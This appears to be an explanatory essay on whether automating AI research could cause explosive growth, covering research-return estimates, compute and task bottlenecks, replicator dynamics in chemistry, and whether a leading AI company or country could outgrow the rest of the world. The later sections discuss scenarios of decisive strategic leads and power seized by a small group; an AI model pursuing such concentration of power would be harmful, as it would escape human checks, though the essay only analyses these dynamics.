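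In the same equation, W becomes infinite soon afterwards. Li and colleagues calculate that this singularity comes after 16.65 months, using these values and an initial growth rate that corresponds to a 4.5-month doubling time. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.9 months. If it takes 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume, the singularity comes after 19.0 months, less than two months after progress reaches ten times today's pace. Li and colleagues offer their dates as illustrations, not forecasts, and Chan and colleagues regard infinite progress as a point where the model breaks down.

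The date is very sensitive to r. The table keeps φ at −0.01 and uses Li and colleagues' starting rate.

| r | Months until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in W by then | Months until W is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 83 | 10¹⁴-fold | 92 |
| 1.2 | 29 | 90,000-fold | 32 |
| 1.39 | 15 | 370-fold | 17 |
| 1.9 | 6 | 13-fold | 7 |

The third column matters because software cannot improve forever. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could rise by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ after full automation before it reached effective limits. Those limits are guesses, but with an r of 1.07, software could easily reach them before progress accelerated tenfold. An r slightly above 1 therefore produces a singularity in the equation but may not produce an explosion in practice.

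The value of λ is also suspicious. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes new knowledge arrive 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most models λ is at or below 1 to allow for duplicated work. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, the singularity comes after 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and φ stays at −0.01, r falls to 0.99 and there is no singularity.

The equation also leaves out the difficulty of using a vast workforce at once. Ho and Whitfill object that, with enough researchers, it predicts unlimited progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries have to be made in sequence. Current training runs can last three months or more, and Li and colleagues proved that a fixed delay of any length removes the singularity.

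### Experiments need hardware

AI research requires experiments as well as researchers, and experiments use hardware, which is held fixed in the software loop. Suppose that effective research is proportional to K^(2/3) L^(1/3), where K is the computing power available for experiments and L is the labour of AI systems. With K fixed, doubling L raises effective research by only 26 percent. Ho and Whitfill point out that this assumption divides r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1. With the average values that Chan and colleagues use, the pace of progress would halve in a year instead of increasing tenfold in about a year and a half.

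Whether that formula is right depends on how easily labour can replace computing. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which companies change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the condition for an explosion in each case. Here γ is the weight on computing, which was two thirds in the example.

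| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1: labour can replace computing | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1: the formula above | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1: computing limits research | φ > 1 |

If the elasticity is below 1, effective research cannot rise above a ceiling, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then keep accelerating only if knowledge makes further discovery so much easier that φ exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

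Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour from the wages, staff numbers and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to labour, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would allow an explosion. But the largest models also grew, so experiments close to their size needed more computing. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

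Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research computing, so they set it at a third of training computing throughout. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

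The better measure depends on whether small experiments reveal what works in large models. If they do, AI researchers could test many ideas with little computing. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithms that improve large models most also take the most computing to find and validate, which favours the pessimistic version.

An elasticity below 1 still allows a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula with an elasticity of 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights on the two inputs, effective research is

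(½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5)

As L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero, leaving 2⁵K, which is 32 times the starting level if K and L both start at 1.

If research effort jumped to that ceiling, with λ = 1 and φ = 0, software would become 32 times as efficient in about six months, instead of the nearly two years it would take at today's pace. By then its growth rate would have fallen back to today's, and it would keep falling. This case fails the condition for an explosion, but companies and governments would still have to deal with the faster progress during those six months.

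Hardware can also limit the value of discoveries already made. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which AI capability equals T × min(W, T), where T is the computing power used for training. Better algorithms raise W, but this helps only until W reaches T. If T is fixed, capability cannot exceed T², however quickly AI systems discover new algorithms.

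### Tasks that only people can do

The software loop also depends on AI systems being able to do every part of research. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) emphasised that rapid progress on some tasks cannot sustain explosive growth if essential ones lag behind. As automated tasks become cheaper, the remaining tasks take up a growing share of the cost and determine the overall rate of progress, which economists call a Baumol effect.

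Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research. If people still have to do a share s of the tasks, unlimited AI labour can multiply research by at most

(1/s)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, the limit is about sixfold when AI systems can do half the tasks and 370-fold when they can do 90 percent. If tasks cannot replace one another at all, σ is zero and the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

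An explosion therefore requires two kinds of progress. AI's *capability* must improve quickly enough to shrink the share of tasks that only people can do, and its *efficiency* quickly enough to supply more AI labour for the other tasks. Otherwise, automating more tasks with the same computing power leaves less of it for each task. Tadepalli defines a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the r of the software loop, measured for running models.

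Tadepalli estimated the return to research by combining the falling cost of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test with three estimates based on training. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and research staff 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives a return of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The capability return uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate assumes that the lengths of 96 test tasks are representative of the work in AI research.

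Both central estimates pass the threshold, but an explosion occurs in only 49 percent of 200,000 simulations that vary the inputs. In another 37 percent, capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not. The opposite happens in 7 percent, and neither improves fast enough in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could lower the figure. It also leaves out full automation and AI systems with better research judgement than any person, which could raise it.

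Efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

Progress may also come in spurts if AI systems are good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary processes whose compute requirements add up. If each uses half the compute and AI systems improve only one, total efficiency can at most double. During the spurt, the growth rate could rise just as it would at the start of an explosion.

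Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI systems may improve fastest at work that a computer can check quickly, such as making programs run faster. W would then accelerate while broader abilities and the economy did not.

### Chips and the wider economy

So far, C has been fixed. If AI systems also design better chips, the software and hardware loops reinforce each other. Suppose AI systems do all the research in both fields, and each 1 percent rise in research effort eventually raises software efficiency by r₁ percent and hardware performance by r₂ percent. The AI workforce is the product of software efficiency and hardware performance, so it rises by r₁ + r₂ percent. Growth accelerates if this sum is above 1. With returns of 0.6 in software and 0.5 in hardware, the sum is 1.1, so the two loops together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

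Bloom and colleagues' data give an r of about 5 for chips, which would easily be enough. However, Chan and colleagues note that research input in those data includes spending on equipment as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower. The hardware loop may still be stronger than the software loop, but each cycle takes much longer.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to a network of sectors, where research in one can make research in others more productive. It adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of loop together overcome diminishing returns.

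Cunningham and colleagues explain that the general test for accelerating growth uses a matrix, or table of numbers. Each entry gives the percentage by which one input's yearly gain rises when another input grows by 1 percent. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates if it is above 1. For software and hardware alone, with equal λ, the condition is r₁ + r₂ > 1.

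In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate just 5 percent of tasks in other sectors. This produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough. That condition is close to Tadepalli's capability requirement. It is uncertain how long automation will continue at its recent pace.

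The economic loop can work even without better software. In the Aghion, Jones and Jones model described earlier, a growing stock of machines is enough for a singularity if φ stays above 0. The software loop has the same threshold when λ = 1, but it relies on more efficient programs instead of more machines. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of advanced AI, conclude that fully automating *production* would be enough to raise economic growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

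This loop adds a link from better technology to higher spending, which Kurzweil's equations lacked. The link already operates within AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year, though Cunningham and colleagues note that investors still fund most of the companies' spending in expectation of future returns. In the wider economy, the link looks weak so far. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years.

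### What companies measure

AI systems already do much of the work in AI research. According to figures that Chan and colleagues collected, AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August, coding agents at OpenAI ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

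These figures measure how much companies use AI, not how much it speeds up research. An agent's workday may produce much more or much less than a person's, and a company can automate most of its coding while its progress still depends on experiments. None of the figures measures r, which is how much W rises when research input doubles.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to connect such reports to the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests, and assumed that software efficiency and research input both triple each year. Under these assumptions, acceleration requires each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

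The best available comparison covers 16 points, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive by the end of roughly this period. That is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the staff's own judgement.

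But the 9 percent is an average, and they also believe the gain per point has been rising. If it rose steadily from zero, the latest point would have added about 17 percent, just above the threshold. With the same steady rise but a true productivity gain of twofold, the latest point would have added about 9 percent. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the whole period than about its end.

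The growth of software efficiency is just as uncertain. The next table shows the r that each estimate listed by Cunningham and colleagues would imply if research input tripled every year.

| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, small initial training runs | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold, the largest initial training runs | 0.8 |
| 3-fold, initial training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold, all stages of development | 1.1 |
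| 10-fold, all stages of development | 2.1 |

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If those agents add a lot of effective labour, staff numbers now understate the growth of research input, and an r estimated from staff numbers would be too high. Cunningham and colleagues could not correct for this because companies do not publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems.

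Even complete records would leave the role of hardware unclear, because companies expanded their computing and their staff at the same time. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Neither method would show whether improvements found in small models also work in the largest ones. Testing this requires enough computing power to train a frontier model, which few organisations have.

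## Competition between self-reproducing rivals

Several companies are automating AI research. Depending on the growth law, feedback could help the leader pull further ahead, or the others could catch up. Chemists and biologists have studied this kind of competition between molecules that copy themselves, whose growth laws they can measure in the laboratory.

### Three outcomes

Suppose two kinds of molecule share a flask, and each grows as

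dx/dt = kxᵖ

The constant k measures how well a kind copies itself, and p is the same for both kinds. The experimenter keeps removing the surplus, so the total stays at 1 and each x is that kind's share of the total.

Draining removes the same proportion of each kind, so it does not change their ratio. The growth rate of x₁/x₂ is the difference between the two kinds' own growth rates:

k₁x₁^(p−1) − k₂x₂^(p−1)

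The shares stop changing when this difference is zero, which happens at

x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−p))

Suppose k₁ is 2 and k₂ is 1, so the first kind is the better copier.

- With p = ½, both survive. Each kind grows more slowly as it becomes more common, and the ratio settles at 2² = 4, which means shares of 80 and 20 percent. If the better copier starts at 90 percent, its growth rate is 2.1 and its rival's is 3.2, so its share falls.
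- With p = 1, the better copier always wins. The growth rates are 2 and 1 whatever the shares, so it rises from 1 percent to 99 percent in 9.2 units of time.
- With p = 2, the starting shares matter. The growth rates are 2x₁ and x₂, which are equal when the better copier has one third of the total. It takes over if it starts above one third and disappears if it starts below. A newcomer with 1 percent grows at a rate of 0.02 while its established rival grows at 0.99, so it fails despite being better.

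The evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry called the outcome for p below 1 "survival of everybody", in contrast to the survival of the fittest. Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, call the outcome for p above 1 "survival of the common". They also show that when p is below 1, molecules coexist even if the flask is not drained. Molecules that multiply freely approach the same final shares, but more slowly.

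The next table keeps the 2:1 ratio and varies p.

| p | Result for the better copier |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 80% |
| 0.9 | settles at 99.9% |
| 1 | takes over from any start |
| 1.1 | takes over if it starts above 0.1% |
| 2 | takes over if it starts above 33% |

Near p = 1, the three outcomes are hard to tell apart. At p = 0.9, the weaker kind survives in theory, but a small accident could wipe it out. At p = 1.1, an established kind has an advantage in theory, but a better newcomer can overcome it even with a tiny starting population.

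### Molecules that stick to their copies

In 1986 the chemist Günter von Kiedrowski reported a short strand of DNA that copied itself without enzymes. The strand, six units long, holds two three-unit pieces side by side until they join into a new strand. The new strand tends to stay attached to the old one, and neither can copy itself until they separate (Strazewski, 2019, *The Beginning of Systems Chemistry*).

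*Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (Meszéna and Szathmáry, 2001) explains how this sticking leads to square-root growth. Let A be the concentration of single strands and B the concentration of pairs. Pairs form at a rate proportional to A² and separate at a rate proportional to B, so at balance B is proportional to A². If most strands are in pairs, the total M is about 2B and A is proportional to √M, so a hundred times as many strands gives only ten times as many single ones. Only single strands can make copies, so dM/dt is also proportional to √M.

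The same mechanism explains coexistence. If strands pair only with their own kind, a common kind slows its own growth more than it slows its rivals' growth. Meszéna and Szathmáry found that this effect disappears if strands pair equally readily with every kind. Pairing then slows all kinds in the same proportion, and the best copier displaces the others.

### Experiments that reached exponential growth

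To measure p, chemists add different amounts of finished strands to identical mixtures and record the initial rate of copying. They then plot the logarithm of this rate against the logarithm of the amount added, and the slope is p. Duim and Otto (2017), in *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems*, warn that pieces may also join without a template. This background reaction lowers the slope, so the measured p can be below 1 even when growth is exponential.

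Von Kiedrowski's strand had a p of ½. Ten years later, Reza Ghadiri's group found square-root growth in self-copying peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. Another group raised p to 0.91 by shortening the peptide so that pairs separated more easily. At that value, a kind that copies itself twice as well as its rival would end up about 2,200 times as common. Von Kiedrowski's group reached exponential growth in 1998 by fixing each strand to a solid surface, where it could not stick to its copy.

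Colomb-Delsuc, Mattia and colleagues (2015), in *Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism*, used stirring instead. Their molecules stack into fibres that grow only at the ends, and each time stirring breaks a fibre, it creates two new ends. The measured exponent p was 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.166, so this alone could not rule out slower growth. In a computer simulation of the same mechanism, p was 1.000 with breakage and about 0.5 without it.

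The exponent of 0.5 in that simulation comes from the steady formation of fibres, not from pairing. If new fibres appear at a constant rate and never break, the number of ends grows in proportion to t and the total material in proportion to t², so the growth rate is proportional to the square root of the total. Measuring an exponent is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

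RNA is harder to copy repeatedly because its double strands are very stable and quickly re-form after separating. In *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025) solved this with three-unit building blocks that coat the separated strands and keep them apart. An RNA enzyme then joins the blocks into new strands. Over 40 cycles of acid, heat and freezing, some short sequences multiplied 1.27- to 1.37-fold per cycle, and up to 60,000-fold in total.

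Exponential growth should let better copiers take over, and an experiment by Tracey Lincoln and Gerald Joyce is consistent with this. They mixed 12 pairs of RNA enzymes in which each enzyme builds its partner from smaller pieces. After each round of copying, they moved 5 percent of the mixture into fresh building blocks. Over 20 transfers, the molecules multiplied about 10²⁵-fold. Of 100 molecules sampled at the end, only seven had their original combination of pieces. The rest had new combinations that formed during the experiment, and a few of these dominated.

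### Can decay restore selection?

In 1999 Lifson and Lifson objected that square-root growth does not guarantee coexistence if the molecules also decay. Suppose that only single strands decay, at a rate d, and that R is the supply of building blocks. Single strands are then responsible for both gains and losses:

dM/dt = (kR − d)A

A strand's abundance, M, affects how fast M changes but not whether it rises or falls. The best copier uses up building blocks until its copying rate per strand, kR, equals the loss rate, d. Every slower kind is then lost faster than it is copied, so it dies out.

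Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry replied that coexistence returns if paired strands decay too. A common kind then loses many strands while they are paired and cannot copy themselves, whereas a rare kind's strands are mostly single. In Meszéna and Szathmáry's version, if single and paired strands decay equally fast, a kind that copies itself half as well as its rival can survive when more than half of the rival's strands are in pairs.

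Colomb-Delsuc and colleagues give a general rule that is consistent with both sides. The weaker replicator dies out only if the exponent for copying, p, is at least as large as the exponent for destruction. When only single strands decay, both exponents are ½, so the weaker replicator dies out. Draining the flask removes strands in proportion to their total number, which makes the exponent for destruction 1, so p must then be at least 1.

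### How many kinds survive?

In a small population, chance can eliminate a kind of replicator that should survive according to the equations. Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, simulated ten kinds of RNA-like strand, one random reaction at a time. With 100,000 molecules, and when the fastest kind copied itself 2.8 times as fast as the slowest, 87 percent of the kinds survived on average. With 1,000 molecules and a 19-fold difference in speed, the average fell to 26 percent.

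Besides chance, the square-root law itself contributed to these losses. With the 19-fold difference, it gives the slowest kind 1/1,330 of the total, which is less than the 0.1 percent that Paczkó and colleagues required to count a kind as surviving. When they made building blocks scarce, kept the differences large and let paired strands decay quickly, usually only one kind survived.

Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, identify a flaw in the power law. With p below 1, the growth rate kx^(p−1) becomes infinite as x approaches zero, so no kind of strand can die out. Real strands rarely meet a partner when they are scarce, so they grow exponentially at a finite rate. If that rate is lower than the draining rate, the kind disappears.

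Their model also shows how one exponential replicator can dominate many other kinds of replicator. At equilibrium, every kind must grow as fast as the flask drains. The exponential replicator has only one growth rate, so the draining rate settles there, and the other kinds settle at whatever concentrations give them the same rate. If the flask can then hold more molecules, the additional molecules are all copies of the exponential replicator, even if it copies itself more slowly than the others.

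### Hypercycles and the advantage of being first

In the 1970s, Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed a system with p above 1, called the hypercycle, in which molecule A helps copy B, B helps copy C, and C helps copy A. Each molecule's growth is proportional to its own concentration times its helper's, so if all three rise together, growth is proportional to x².

*Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* treats competing hypercycles as two replicators that each make their own enzyme. It finds the same threshold as in the example with p = 2 and describes the result as a "once-forever" decision because a better hypercycle cannot replace an established one. The review *Hypercycle* uses this to explain why life has a single genetic code and builds its molecules in only one of two mirror-image forms. The explanation is hard to test because nobody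 can observe the losing systems.

An established hypercycle is still vulnerable to mutants that benefit from the other molecules without helping them replicate. According to *Prebiotic replicase evolution in a surface-bound metabolic system*, such parasites eventually reduce the system to one kind of molecule, unless membranes divide the molecules into compartments.

Duim and Otto describe an experiment in which three RNA enzymes each built the next in a ring. Together, the enzymes produced 125 times as much finished RNA as they did in isolation. This shows that cooperation helped, but not that p was 2.

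### When a lead widens

Companies and countries do not share a flask, but the same comparison of growth rates applies. If two rivals independently follow dx/dt = f(x), the ratio of the leader to the follower grows at the rate

f(x₁)/x₁ − f(x₂)/x₂

A proportional lead therefore widens exactly when the leader's growth rate, f(x)/x, is higher than the follower's. If f(x)/x always rises with x, every such lead widens.

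The follower takes the same path as the leader, a fixed time behind. If the delay is six months, the ratio between them equals the factor by which the leader has grown over the past six months. That ratio stays constant in exponential growth and rises when the growth rate increases, even though the delay never changes.

The table shows the ratio for rivals that start at 1.0 and 0.9.

| Law, dx/dt = | t = 0 | t = 0.99 | t = 3 | t = 5 |
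|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| x | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| x + x ln x | 1.11 | 1.33 | 8.3 | 6.2 million |
| x² | 1.11 | 12.1 | – | – |

Under dx/dt = x², the leader reaches 100 at t = 0.99, when the follower is at 8.3. The leader becomes infinite at t = 1 and the follower at t = 1.11. Under Kurzweil's logarithmic law, neither becomes infinite in finite time, but the lead still grows without limit, and the logarithm of the lead grows exponentially.

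In Kurzweil's other route to a double exponential, growing spending, the growth rate depends only on spending. If both rivals spend the same amount, knowledge grows double-exponentially for both, but a lead of 1.11 stays at 1.11. Double-exponential growth widens a lead only when the acceleration comes from the rivals' own progress.

### Rival AI companies

Ord warns that self-improving AI would widen the gap between the leading system and one a few months behind, making it more likely that the winner takes all. Chan and colleagues add that a state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that fear of this could lead its rivals to attack first.

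This could happen quickly in the software model with a singularity after about 17 months. If a rival needs three months to reach the leader's present level, the leader's software is 1.5 times as efficient as the rival's at the start, 3.6 times as efficient after a year and 14 times as efficient after 15 months.

This assumes that both companies have the same amount of hardware. Hardware is part of the constant k, and at an exponent of about 1.39, a larger k can make up for a large head start. A rival with twice the computing power would eventually overtake any leader whose software was less than about 12 times as efficient as the rival's, if neither reached a ceiling first. An early lead would matter much more if the exponent were 2.

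If r is below 1, a head start matters less over time. For example, if r is ⅔ and one company has twice as much hardware as its rival, its software ends up four times as efficient whichever company started ahead, the same 80–20 split as with the molecules. Because it is uncertain whether experiments need more hardware, r could be above or below 1, so the winner-take-all argument is uncertain too.

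A bottleneck that all companies share can keep a lead constant. If every company needs three months to train a new model, and each model improves on the last by the same percentage, the ratio between rivals doesn't change. If the bottleneck instead slows every company by the same proportion, the lead still widens, but more slowly. As with the molecules, followers catch up only if size slows the leader more than it slows them.

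### Could one country outgrow the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the argument to national economies. Countries that all grow exponentially at the same rate keep their shares of world output. If AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, and growth may accelerate. If every country follows the same hyperbolic growth law, the largest eventually produces more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

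Rivals that trade with one another count as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries trade with one another, their combined economy is three times as large and grows faster. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output. Forethought considers this possible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

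No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Forethought suggests that an abrupt end to trade might cut output to a third everywhere, which would leave each country's share of world output unchanged. But the losses might be unequal. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of its output and the others lost nothing, it would fall to half their combined size and lose the race. Becoming self-sufficient gradually would be safer.

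Forethought considers copying the strongest objection to the claim that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies without discovering them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there, so the new robots might be built mainly outside the United States. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Either a bloc of allies facing authoritarian rivals or a small group that had seized power might make that effort.

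A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, disagrees that this would take such an effort. The commenter argues that leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace, so they would not speed up a hundredfold just because the leader's progress did.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the follower does no research of its own but closes a fraction m of the gap each year, while the leader grows at a rate g. The follower's level, as a share of the leader's, then settles at

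m/(m + g)

With the copying rate m at 50 percent a year and the leader's growth rate g at 10 percent, the follower stays at 83 percent of the leader's level. If g rises a hundredfold and m does not change, the follower falls to 5 percent, but if m also rises a hundredfold, it stays at 83 percent. The reply is therefore right about copying by humans, but followers could also use AI systems to copy, and a leader that sells AI services abroad would help them do so.

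A majority bloc may also be politically hard to form. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may refuse to join. Forethought replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away.

Even a huge lead may be temporary if technology has a ceiling. Suppose two countries follow the earlier law dx/dt = 0.05x²(1 − x/1,000), starting at 1.0 and 0.9. The leader is about a hundred times ahead when it nears the ceiling in year 20, but the follower gets there just over two years later.

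Forethought argues that a leader could make its advantage permanent by taking resources in space before its rivals caught up, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of those resources.

A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and acquires $1 trillion of machines and other physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake everyone else's in nine months. Forethought estimates one doubling a year just after AI matches human abilities, and at that rate overtaking would take almost nine years. It later judged faster doubling more plausible if a software intelligence explosion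 came first.
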